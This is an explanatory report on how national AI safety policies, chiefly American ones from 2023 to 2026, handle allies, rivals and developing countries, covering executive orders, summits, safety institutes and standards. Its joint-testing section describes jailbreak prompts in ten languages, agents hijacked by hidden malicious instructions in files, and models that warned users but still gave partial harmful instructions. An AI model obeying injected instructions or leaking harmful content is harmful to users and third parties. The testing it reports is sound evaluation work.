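# How National AI Safety Policies Treat Allies, Rivals and Developing Countries

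## What the international part of a national AI safety policy contains

A national AI safety policy is a government's official plan, order or law for managing the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Most of it usually covers domestic matters, such as the tests companies run before releasing a model or how ministries may use AI. The international part sets out which countries the government will work with, which ones it will keep its technology from, what it will do for countries that have little AI of their own, and which rights it will defend abroad.

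National AI safety policies vary a good deal in how much space they give to international matters. US President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), has thirteen sections, one of them wholly about American leadership abroad. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House released in July 2025 under Biden's successor, Donald Trump, has three "pillars", the third of which is international diplomacy and security. The law firm Davis Polk counted about 16 of the plan's more than 100 actions under that pillar. By contrast, Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time), Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), does not instruct any agency to approach a foreign government.

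### Why a safety policy reaches abroad

A government can regulate some uses of AI, such as those in public hospitals, without any other country's consent. Domestic rules are not enough for the strongest models, and the first reason is that models can be copied across borders. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. When a developer posts the weights online, anyone in any country can download and run the model, and can also remove the developer's safeguards. Biden's order listed the removal of safeguards among the security risks of such open-weight models.

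Competitors can also partly copy a closed model by asking it many questions and training a new model on the answers, a technique called distillation. In June 2026, Trump told the defence, energy and intelligence agencies to help American companies guard against "malicious distillation attacks" (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026).

Attacks cross borders even more easily than models do. Someone in one country can use a model from a second country to break into a power grid in a third. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes a 2026 case in which the American company Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos was very good at finding flaws in computer code, which a hostile user could exploit to break into systems. Anthropic and the Trump administration at first tried to restrict access to the model, but AI experts soon recognised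 that other companies, some of them Chinese, had similar capabilities or would have them shortly. This case suggests that restricting one company in one country does little more than delay access to such capabilities, though the delay may still be useful.

The third reason is chips. Developers train frontier models on large numbers of specialised chips, and only a few countries can supply them. American companies design most of the leading chips, factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced ones, and the most advanced machines in those factories come from the Netherlands. This gives a handful of governments a means of control that they lack with ordinary software. They can impose export controls, which are rules that forbid or license the sale of a technology to certain countries or buyers. It also makes every country, including the United States, dependent on others. Trump's memorandum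 reflects this dependence in its aim of a supply chain "that cannot be severed in times of conflict".

The international part also covers technical standards, which are agreed specifications or procedures, usually voluntary, that a standards body issues. If two countries test the same model for its ability to help someone build a weapon, but define that ability and report the results differently, the company does the work twice and neither government can use the other's results. Biden's order therefore told the Secretary of Commerce to prepare a joint effort on standards with allies and standards bodies, possibly starting with shared terminology. *Navigating the new reality of international AI policy* (Fuelle and Lang, 2025) argues, on business as well as safety grounds, that companies want certainty, that developers still don't report evaluation results consistently or reliably, and that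 governments should use existing international forums to keep their approaches interoperable, meaning that one country's rules and tests can work alongside another's.

The case for shared standards is strongest where a few companies sell to the whole world, as with frontier models. It also depends on governments wanting compatible approaches, and Fuelle and Lang concede that since the start of 2025 many had turned to trying to win a "global AI race" instead.

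### Allies, rivals and developing countries

Policies sort foreign countries into roughly three groups, though few of them do so openly.

An ally is a country that a government treats as a trusted partner in security or technology. A rival is one it regards as a strategic competitor, which in AI mainly describes how the United States and China see each other. Developing countries are low- and middle-income states, most of which have little AI computing power or research funding of their own. How a policy treats a country depends largely on which group the country is in. In his memorandum, Trump tells the Secretary of State to draw up a strategy for sharing findings about foreign AI threats with "allies and partners". A rival can expect export controls and, at best, an emergency communication line. A developing country may get training, money or computing power, or a sales offer.

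Each government chooses these labels itself, so they reflect only its own view of a relationship. American texts are fairly blunt about rivals. Biden's order refers to "our competitors", and the 2026 memorandum to "adversaries and strategic competitors". The Action Plan declares a race for "global dominance in artificial intelligence", and Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, identifies China as the other competitor.

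Chinese officials use different words for the same relationship. Days after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the two countries "leading AI powers" that need to work together, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a report from China's state news agency, Xinhua. President Xi Jinping went further during the visit and said the two should be "partners rather than rivals", according to Townhall, which took the remark from a social media post.

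China presents itself to poorer countries as a partner and convener, most clearly through the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists ten African and twelve Asian countries among the founding signatories, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. China says the body's aim is international cooperation and global governance of AI. By contrast, one goal of the US Action Plan is to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*.

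This vocabulary is not good evidence of how governments act. Guo was speaking in the week after a summit, when it is easy to speak warmly, and the administration that wrote of a race later agreed to regular talks with its rival. The groups also overlap. A low-income country can be a security partner of Washington and buy Chinese models in the same year, and its government may see no contradiction. A drafter who assigns it to one group will probably miss what it wants from the others.

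### Four questions for any such policy

One paragraph of Biden's order covers most of the subject in a few lines. He promised to work with allies on a framework for AI's risks, and to promote safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors". He also promised to lead international work so that every country gains from AI, and so that the technology does not widen inequalities or endanger human rights. The paragraph raises three questions, and the order's later history raises a fourth.

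- *Cooperation.* With whom does the government work, on what, and how far? Two allies may let each other's experts test unreleased models. Two rivals may manage only an incident channel, an agreed line by which one government warns the other of a serious AI accident or misuse. The difficulty is that knowledge about how a model fails can also be knowledge about how to build or attack one.

- *Fairness to countries with less.* Can countries without much computing power use AI, and do they have a say in the rules? Governments call one answer capacity building: training, money, data, computing power or advice, so that a country can use and govern AI itself. Another answer is to sell it the technology. The Action Plan proposes "full-stack" export packages, in which chips, data systems, models, security and applications go abroad together, and GovCIO Media gives the purpose as countering the influence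 of rivals. A buyer may do well out of such a package, but its needs are not what the seller designed it around.

- *Human rights.* Which people abroad does the policy protect, and from what? They do not vote in the country that writes it, so their protection depends on a drafter remembering them. When Biden ordered a separate memorandum on security uses of AI, he asked for safeguards for the rights and safety of Americans and, "in appropriate contexts, non-United States persons". The accountability clause in Trump's 2026 memorandum refers to American civil liberties and the privacy of American citizens.

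- *Durability.* Will the promise outlast the government that made it? Biden's order ended with a standard clause under which nobody can enforce any part of it in court, and it lasted less than fifteen months. Talks can be as fragile as orders. American and Chinese officials held a first government dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that channel "did not survive the U.S. political transition", in the words of Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

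The goals of a policy's international section can conflict. An agreement mild enough for a rival to sign will tend to include little on human rights. A binding treaty takes longer to negotiate than a joint statement, and the governments that began the talks sometimes leave office before they finish.

### The forms a policy can take

Part of the answer on durability lies in the kind of document a government chooses.

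| Form | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | A written instruction from the US president to federal agencies, which a later president can revoke alone | Biden's order of October 2023 |
| Strategy paper | A published statement of aims and planned actions, with no legal force of its own | The AI Action Plan of July 2025 |
| Statute | A law that a legislature passes, and that normally only a legislature can repeal | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
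| Regulation | A binding rule that an agency writes under powers from a statute | American export controls on AI chips |
| Treaty | An agreement between states that binds them in international law, usually once they have ratified it | The Shanghai agreement of July 2026 |
| Political commitment | A promise between governments that is not binding in law | The US-China agreement of September 2026 |

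According to Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, an American executive order has a number, appears in the Federal Register (the government's official gazette), and cites the authority on which the president acts. A presidential memorandum is similar but can be less public. Trump's memorandum of June 2026 announces a classified annex, so outsiders can read only part of the policy. An executive order also cannot provide its own funding. Both Biden's and Trump's orders make their instructions subject to "the availability of appropriations", so Congress decides whether there is money to carry them out.

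The policy database AGORA classifies the *2025 AI Action Plan* as applying mainly to the government rather than to private companies. Foreign readers should treat the plan's export packages and diplomatic aims as intentions that agencies have to carry out by other means.

"Regulation" has different legal meanings in the United States and the European Union, which can mislead anyone comparing their policies. In the United States it means an agency's rule, while in the European Union it means a law that the Union's legislature adopts and that applies directly in every member state, such as the EU AI Act. Binding law can also change. Fuelle and Lang report that by mid-2025 the Union was already looking for ways to simplify the Act's implementation, while 44 European chief executives asked for a delay.

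As for the Shanghai agreement, Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, calls it a treaty.

### A short timeline

- *30 October 2023.* Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
- *20 January 2025.* Trump revokes it on the first day of a new term, along with dozens of other Biden orders and memoranda, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).
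- *23 July 2025.* The White House releases the AI Action Plan.
- *2 June 2026.* Trump signs Executive Order 14409, under which developers may voluntarily give the government early access to frontier models. The order rules out using that scheme to create mandatory licensing.
- *5 June 2026.* Trump issues the memorandum on AI in national security. This is the date in the official record, the Office of the Federal Register's *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026); Klare gives 6 June.
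- *16 July 2026.* Twenty-nine countries sign the agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, as Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports.
- *26 September 2026.* After Xi's state visit to Washington, news agencies report that the United States and China have agreed on a regular AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) puts the next round of talks in November.

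The last entry goes by two names. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the Trump administration now calls all AI "Super Intelligence", so the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) prints the two governments' sentences one after the other, and they match almost word for word except that the Chinese text has "AI" wherever the American one has "SI". Both names refer to the same technology, and the American one does not limit the talks to future machines more intelligent than people.

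The Trump administration cooperated as well as competed, so these dates don't show a simple change from cooperation under Biden to competition under Trump. Klare sees the two directives of June 2026 as a turn towards caution by an administration that had first given companies a fairly free hand, and the agreement with China followed within four months.

### Military and intelligence matters

Biden's 2023 executive order is the main American text on AI diplomacy. Its two chief diplomatic clauses cover wider engagement with allies and work on global technical standards, but both apply only "outside of military and intelligence areas", which excludes a large part of what governments worry about. The clauses on an international framework for AI risks, development abroad and protecting critical infrastructure do not include those words.

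Biden's 2023 order left most military and intelligence matters to a separate National Security Memorandum, which he told the White House staff to prepare within 270 days. The memorandum was issued in 2024. When Trump revoked the order in January 2025, he left the memorandum in place and started a review of all Biden's security memoranda. It remained in effect until June 2026, when Trump replaced it with his own. The 2024 and 2026 memoranda are therefore better documents than the 2023 order for comparing the two presidents on military AI.

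## Writing the instructions: American policy in 2023 and 2025

An aim such as "cooperate with allies on AI risks" has no effect until an official has to act on it. Biden's 2023 order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, sets out its international aims in one paragraph, then gives instructions to particular officials in Section 11, "Strengthening American Leadership Abroad". The order fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, and Section 11 fills less than two of them. The section's four clauses, lettered (a) to (d), differ a lot in how much they require.

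### Section 11, clause by clause

In clause (a), Biden put the Secretary of State in charge of the diplomacy. The Secretary had to expand contacts with allies and partners, largely to help them understand existing and planned American AI policies. The Secretary also had to "lead efforts to establish a strong international framework" for managing AI's risks and using its benefits. This included encouraging allies to support voluntary commitments like those American companies had already made, and developing common regulatory principles for foreign nations. The clause sets no deadline, requires no document and doesn't define "strong". It also told the Secretary to coordinate the work under "subsections (b), (c), (d), and (e)", although Section 11 has no subsection (e), perhaps because the drafters cut a clause late and missed the cross-reference.

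Clause (b) covers technical standards and starts just as loosely, requiring the Secretary of Commerce only to "lead preparations for a coordinated effort" with allies and standards bodies. Biden then made more concrete demands, asking for a plan for global engagement on AI standards within 270 days and a report to the President on priority actions 180 days after that. The plan "may include" work on terminology, data handling, verifying that systems are trustworthy, and risk management. Commerce had to follow the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from its own standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

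Clause (c) concerns developing countries, though Biden's phrase was "contexts beyond United States borders". It gave the Secretary of State and the head of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), then the government's main foreign aid agency, 365 days to produce a playbook and a research agenda. The playbook was to apply NIST's framework to social, economic and human rights conditions abroad. The agenda was for AI research abroad and had to cover AI's effects on jobs in different countries.

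Under clause (d), the Secretary of Homeland Security had to work with allies to prevent and recover from AI-related failures in critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Within 270 days, the department had to produce a plan to encourage the adoption of American AI safety guidelines for the owners and operators of such systems, and 180 days later it had to report to the President. The clause opens with "cross-border and global" risks, but the report only had to cover risks to infrastructure in the United States.

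| Clause | Official | Verb | Product | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(i) | State | "lead efforts" | None | None |
| (a)(ii) | State | "lead efforts" | None beyond the "framework" itself | None |
| (b)(i) | Commerce | "establish" | Plan for engagement on standards | 26 July 2024 |
| (b)(ii) | Commerce | "submit" | Report to the President | 180 days after the plan |
| (c)(i) | State and USAID | "publish" | AI in Global Development Playbook | 29 October 2024 |
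| (c)(ii) | State and USAID | "develop" | Global AI Research Agenda | 29 October 2024 |
| (d), opening | Homeland Security | "lead efforts" | None | None |
| (d)(i) | Homeland Security | "develop" | Plan for infrastructure guidelines | 26 July 2024 |
| (d)(ii) | Homeland Security | "submit" | Report to the President | 180 days after the plan |

### Which duties can an outsider check?

A duty is checkable if someone outside the government can say on a given day whether it has been met. For example, anyone can check whether State and USAID published a playbook by 29 October 2024. State's duty to "lead efforts" towards a strong framework is less checkable, because one meeting in one capital would arguably count, and it is hard to think of evidence that would prove State had failed to do it.

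*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) divides government duties into three types. "Time-boxed" duties have a deadline, "open-ended" duties require a definite action but have no deadline, and "ongoing" duties have neither a deadline nor a specific product. By these definitions, Section 11 contains six time-boxed duties, and every duty that begins with "lead efforts" is ongoing.

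In late 2022, Lawrence and colleagues searched public records for signs that agencies had carried out 45 requirements from two executive orders of Trump's first term and a 2020 statute. They could confirm only about a quarter. Agencies had missed the deadline on seven, and for 26 the researchers couldn't tell. Within the two orders, agencies did better on requirements that set a date and called for a specific product.

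That doesn't show that deadlines make agencies work. Agencies missed all four of the statute's deadlines, and some of the finished products came about 16 months late. A deadline mostly makes such failures easier to see. Part of the difference may also be that a published report is easier to find than a continuing effort. *By the Numbers* (2023), from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), makes a similar caveat that dated duties are carried out more often, or at least that the public can verify them more often.

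The same analysis counted 150 requirements in Biden's order, of which 42 had no deadline. Section 11 was among the sections with a higher share of ongoing duties, which Stanford HAI attributed to the need for continuing engagement there. This is a reasonable defence of the instruction to "lead efforts". No president can order an official to obtain another government's consent by a set date, and a public deadline weakens a negotiator's position. Still, Biden could have asked for something within the State Department's control, such as an annual public list of the governments it had approached and what they had agreed to.

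Outsiders also can't check whether an agency met a deadline if they can't see the product. Of the six dated products in Section 11, the playbook is the only one that officials had to "publish". An agency can "establish" a plan, "develop" an agenda or "submit" a report to the President without releasing it. The wider record of the order suggests this is a real problem. The White House said agencies had completed every task due in the first 180 days. Stanford HAI's *Tracking the U.S. AI Executive Order* could confirm 49 of those 69 tasks from other public evidence. It found that another 11 were in progress, and it found no conclusive evidence for the remaining nine.

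Checkable duties aren't necessarily the valuable ones, either. The standards plan only "may include" its four subjects, so a thin document on terminology would have met the deadline. An international framework would have been worth far more than any of the six documents, but its instruction is the vaguest. A drafter who keeps only the checkable duties will end up with little more than a list of reports. It is probably better to keep the ambitious duty and attach a checkable one to it, as Biden did in clauses (b) and (d) but not in (a).

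### Counting the days

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Stanford HAI's tracker lists the 270-day deadline as 26 July 2024 and the 365-day deadline as 29 October 2024, both before the November 2024 election.

The deadlines for the two reports to the President were different because they fell 180 days after the agency finished its plan. If Commerce issued its standards plan on the last permitted day, 26 July 2024, its report was due on 22 January 2025. Trump took office and revoked the order on 20 January. The same arithmetic applies to Homeland Security, so either department could have met every deadline and still not have reported before the order was revoked. If a department finished its plan three days early, on 23 July, its report was due on 19 January, Biden's last full day in office.

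Two weeks after the order was issued, Stanford researchers suggested that its short deadlines might reflect a push to finish before the end of Biden's term, since a new president could revoke it. By their count, 94% of the deadlines fell within the first year, but the two Section 11 reports were among the few exceptions. A drafter can avoid this risk by giving the second product its own calendar date, well before the next inauguration.

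### What Section 13 withholds

Section 13 contains the usual limits on money and lawsuits, which affect the promises made to foreigners elsewhere in the order. State and USAID had to write their playbook with whatever money Congress had already given them. Neither an allied government waiting for the standards plan nor a charity waiting for the playbook could have sued to get it.

That left pressure from the White House. Biden set up an AI Council under the deputy chief of staff for policy to see that agencies carried out the order on time. Its members included the heads of State, Commerce, Homeland Security and USAID. Such a council can be quite effective, but only while the president cares about the result.

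### The third pillar of the 2025 Action Plan

Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed its replacement, Executive Order 14179. It called for an action plan and, according to the text CustomsMobile reprints, an immediate review of everything agencies had done under the old order. The plan was due within 180 days, according to the AI Law Wiki's page on *America's AI Action Plan*. That deadline fell on 22 July 2025, and the White House released the plan the next day.

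The full text at AGORA sorts the third pillar's 16 "recommended policy actions" under seven headings. Seven concern export controls and related protection of technology. Four concern testing models for national security risks, three biosecurity, one exports to allies, and one Chinese influence in international bodies. (One recommendation about testing appears twice, word for word, so there are really 15.)

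The White House wants the Commerce Department to collect proposals from groups of companies for exporting full-stack AI packages. Once Commerce has chosen among them, the State Department and public lenders such as the Export-Import Bank would help close deals that meet American security requirements.

The State and Commerce Departments should "vigorously advocate" in international bodies for approaches that promote innovation and counter authoritarian influence. These bodies include the United Nations, the G7 and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that sets telecoms standards.

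The recommendations on export controls are more technical. They include exploring ways to verify where advanced chips are, working with intelligence agencies to catch smuggling, and controlling the parts of chipmaking machines as well as the machines. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's renamed AI safety institute, would test whether American frontier models can help with cyberattacks and weapons, and would check rivals' models for backdoors, which are hidden ways for an attacker to get in.

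Most of the 16 recommendations name an agency, but none has a deadline, so none can be judged late. A few would produce something an outsider could look for, such as an export programme, a new rule on chipmaking parts, or the "technology diplomacy strategic plan" that State should write. Wording such as "explore" and "vigorously advocate" is no easier to check than "lead efforts" was in 2023.

On the day the plan was released, Trump signed Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025). It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 21 October 2025, to "establish and implement" the export programme the plan had recommended. The other two orders he signed dealt with permits for data centres and ideological bias in models the government buys, so selling abroad was the only part of the third pillar that got a deadline that day.

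On biosecurity, the White House plan says it will be "essential to work with allies and partners" so that other countries adopt screening of orders for synthetic DNA, but none of its three recommendations calls for contacting a foreign government. They cover federally funded laboratories, data sharing among suppliers, and model testing. The plan's four separate recommendations on testing don't mention allied institutes either, although they are in its international pillar.

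### Who does the work, and what other countries get

The 2023 section assigned the international work to diplomats, standards officials, aid officials and Homeland Security. In the 2025 pillar, Commerce has the largest role. State leads one recommendation and shares the lead on two more, while USAID and Homeland Security have no role. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are now included, whereas the two main diplomatic clauses of the 2023 section excluded defense and intelligence.

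In 2023, Section 11 offered allies talks and joint work without particular conditions. The 2025 offer is more tangible, with hardware, models and software for "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", but it has conditions. Allies should adopt American export controls and not "backfill", which means selling a rival what American companies may not. If allies do backfill, the White House proposes to use tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology.

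Unlike the 2023 policy, the third pillar of the 2025 plan makes no recommendations specifically for developing countries. They can take part as customers, perhaps with a loan from the US International Development Finance Corporation. The pillar also drops the research agenda's concern with jobs abroad, the common regulatory principles, any proposal to discuss safety with competitors, and the phrase "rights-affirming", which Biden had used to describe the AI he wanted to promote abroad. The closest it comes to human rights is a complaint that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

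Comparing only the two texts somewhat exaggerates the change, because Biden's restrictions were in other documents. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out in comments on the plan in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) that Biden relied heavily on chip export controls, and that a January 2025 proposal for worldwide rules on access to computing power caused a backlash among allies. Her colleague Michael Depp thinks the American position on international bodies barely moved. The United States had long been sceptical of enforceable UN rules for AI, and had proposed some of the "vague codes of conduct" that the White House now criticised.

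### The case for each approach

Biden argued that leadership is "not measured solely by the technological advancements our country makes", and that a leading country must also develop the safeguards and promote them to everyone else. This makes sense for risks that cross borders, since an American safeguard does limited good if the same accident can start elsewhere. But Section 11 gives foreign governments very little reason to cooperate. It offers explanation, encouragement and documents, so a government that preferred looser rules would have lost nothing by ignoring them.

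In 2025, the White House described AI as a race in which whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. It argued that other countries will buy AI from someone, so failing to supply them would be an "unforced error" that sends them to America's rivals. It also argued that heavy regulation, at home or through international bodies, would slow the United States down. Ylli Bajraktari, who runs the Special Competitive Studies Project, welcomed the White House's plan for these reasons. His organization had been urging an AI export package of this kind since 2022. In *Winning the AI Race*, he describes the international bodies as battlegrounds over the rules for AI.

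As a precedent for the export argument, Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS recalls that the Chinese telecoms company Huawei often beat Western competitors in 4G and 5G networks because it sold financing, equipment and support together. But Chilukuri also sees a tension between announcing a bid for "dominance" and asking allies to build on American technology, when foreign governments already worry about depending on American cloud companies. Chilukuri's colleague Emily Kilcrease doubts that the threats would work, because controls that reach into other countries are the hardest to enforce and the easiest to evade. Kilcrease would rather offer allies something for cooperating, such as faster export licences.

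I think the plan's main weakness is that it needs the same governments to be both willing customers and obedient enforcers, and threatening them makes them less willing to buy. Poorer buyers may object simply because the products on offer don't meet their needs. Egan notes that American companies have focused on ever more capable models and underinvested in the practical applications that many foreign partners want most, which leaves an opening for China.

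## Working with allies on testing, standards and warnings

To work with allies on AI safety, a government has to choose a forum, agree on what to share, test models jointly, write standards and set up a way to pass on urgent warnings. Governments have tried all of these since 2023. The joint tests are the best documented, and they show how hard it is for two countries to get the same result when they test the same model.

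### Choosing a forum

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, two days after Biden signed his executive order. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the European Union. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to study the risks together, but took on no specific duties. A smaller group, without China, also agreed with several AI companies that governments should help test new models before release.

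At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed a declaration and a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks explaining when they would consider a model's risks too severe. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed a longer statement, but China did not.

The Paris summit of February 2025 dropped "safety" from its title and became the AI Action Summit. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain declined. A British government spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal sufficiently with national security. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry, and warned other countries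 against working with authoritarian governments on AI. Adding the security passages Britain wanted would therefore not have met Vance's objection to regulation. The series continued in New Delhi in February 2026.

The Paris text had twice as many signatories as the Bletchley one, but the United States, which has the leading AI companies, did not sign it. Broad forums often have this problem. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, expect the deepest cooperation among like-minded economic and security allies, because larger groups have less common ground. They point out that the United States and China each supported the other's UN resolution on AI, but their direct cooperation remained narrow.

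A small group of allies can share secrets and agree on a test within weeks. But it can't bind the countries outside it, some of which build strong models or will suffer from their misuse. Countries are also more likely to follow a standard they helped to write, so Kerry and colleagues want more low- and middle-income countries in the global standards bodies.

They propose many overlapping forums rather than one central body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, an idea that UN Secretary-General António Guterres and OpenAI's Sam Altman had both put forward. If one forum stalls, another can carry on, much as the internet sends traffic around a broken link. The comparison is a little generous, because internet traffic gets through only when every machine follows the same protocols, and governments have no equivalent. Each extra forum also needs delegates, which a small ministry may not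 have.

A government can decide separately how widely to share each kind of work. Testing methods remain almost as useful when shared widely, but details of an unpatched weakness should go to very few people.

### The network of AI safety institutes

The main group for cooperation on testing is a network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. It grew out of the Seoul statement of intent and began work at a meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only developing country among them, and China and India are not members.

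In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety. CFG's *The AI Safety Institute Network* notes that the members share a broad aim from Seoul, but each decides for itself what the aim means and how its institute should function. A country can therefore join without a laboratory that can test a frontier model.

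In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on crime and national security rather than bias or freedom of speech. In June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and also told CAISI to oppose "burdensome" foreign rules on American technology.

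In December, the network also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, described this as part of a wider trend. However, the Canadian, Singaporean and Australian institutes still have "safety" in their names.

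The network's daily work probably changed less than its name. In 2024, its testers were already studying how to measure models, and they said they weren't trying to produce new safety results. But the network's stated purpose did change. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* justifies better measurement as a way to build public trust, which ministers want so that more people and businesses will adopt AI. An institute meant to build trust may find it awkward to publish results that make people trust AI less.

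### Agreeing what to share

Testers in different countries can exchange methods, results, access to models and knowledge of particular weaknesses. Methods are the easiest to share. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement that the members published in February 2026. For example, the members agreed that testers should state their aim before they begin, explain their choices well enough for others to repeat the work, and report how uncertain the results are.

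The same document lists what to share and what to withhold as an open question. A full account of how a tester got dangerous information out of a model lets other testers check the work, but it also lets an attacker repeat it.

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's institute has since proposed that testers disclose a test's purpose and method but withhold questions about cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with the details of successful attacks on safeguards. Withholding questions also keeps the test useful, because a developer that trains a model on published questions will raise the model's score without making it more capable.

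Allies need to agree before a joint test starts whether the published results will identify each model. In the network's second and third joint tests, the members published their findings without saying which model had produced which result. That may make companies more willing to take part, but a buyer can't use the results to choose a safer model.

### Testing the same model in different countries

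The network has published three large joint tests.

| | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October–November 2024 | Early 2025 | Mid-2025 |
| Led by | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore | Singapore (fraud and data leaks), United Kingdom (cybersecurity) |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Unnamed open and closed models |
| Languages | 14 in one part | 10 | 9 in the fraud and data part |
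| Subject | Maths, reading, languages | Whether safeguards work in other languages | AI agents |

*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the first test, in which experts from three institutes ran the same model and met every week to compare results. One part used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The model scored 96.4% in the American team's test and 89.9% in Singapore's.

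The teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the differences to how their software picked out the final answer and how much text they let the model write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

The gap was larger on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions with no answer, and it wasn't due to a bug. The same model scored 82.7 for the American team, which had asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving its instructions. It scored 77.5 for the Singaporean team, which gave basic instructions and four examples, and 73.3 for the British team, which gave basic instructions and no examples. If all three governments had set a pass mark of 80, the model would have passed only in the United States.

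The second test covered safeguards in ten languages, including English. Members translated over 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) (Vij, Chua and colleagues, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026). Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in the other languages than in English, though within about 10–15%. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, the models sometimes warned the user and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway.

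A tester working only in English would have missed this, which is a practical reason for a diverse membership. Still, most languages had few reviewers, and the results come from a single run.

The third test covered agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out a task. In the Singapore-led part, testers gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests that exposed the agent to a hidden malicious instruction, for example in a file it had to read. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks.

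*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one agent behaved acceptably on about 46% of tasks and the other on about 23%. Even on their best groups of tasks, the agents reached about 60–70%, compared with about 99% in the earlier test of ordinary chat.

These scores reflect incompetence as well as danger, because on some tasks testers failed agents that couldn't use the tools. Canadian testers found the reverse in Farsi, where agents were sometimes harder to hijack than in English, apparently because they were not competent enough to carry out the attacker's instructions. The testers expect agents to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

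The testers also used two other models to grade the agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that their average disagreement with human graders was about 23% and 28%, and that in most languages the models were more lenient than the humans. A government that automates its grading to save money will therefore tend to overestimate safety.

In the cybersecurity part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open-weight models on hacking exercises. Some failures had little to do with the models. One exercise's instructions gave the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

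Seah and colleagues' detailed results show that Model E got worse at higher "temperature", a setting that makes output more random, while Model F was hardly affected. Their summary of findings swaps the two models, and UK AISI repeats the error. This doesn't change the advice to tune the setting for each model, but it suggests that joint reports need an outside reader before publication.

The United States helped lead the first test but isn't among the named participants in the second or third. The testers in the third still used some American work, CAISI's version of one of the two sets of hacking exercises.

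### Writing standards

Standards are meant to let everyone else use the methods that a few experts work out when they jointly test a model. On 26 July 2024, the day it was due, NIST published NIST AI 100-5, the plan for global engagement on AI standards that Biden's executive order had required.

NIST's plan sorts subjects by how ready they are for standards work. NIST judged terminology, testing methods and risk management to be urgent and ready, while ways of explaining a model's output needed much more research first. This order is sensible because an early standard can lock in a poor method for years. NIST also wanted American agencies to exchange more information with foreign counterparts and to help a wider range of countries take part.

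NIST can't produce international standards alone. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), experts, many from companies, draft standards, often over years, and national standards bodies vote on them. A plan like NIST AI 100-5 can only commit the American side to taking part and bringing good proposals.

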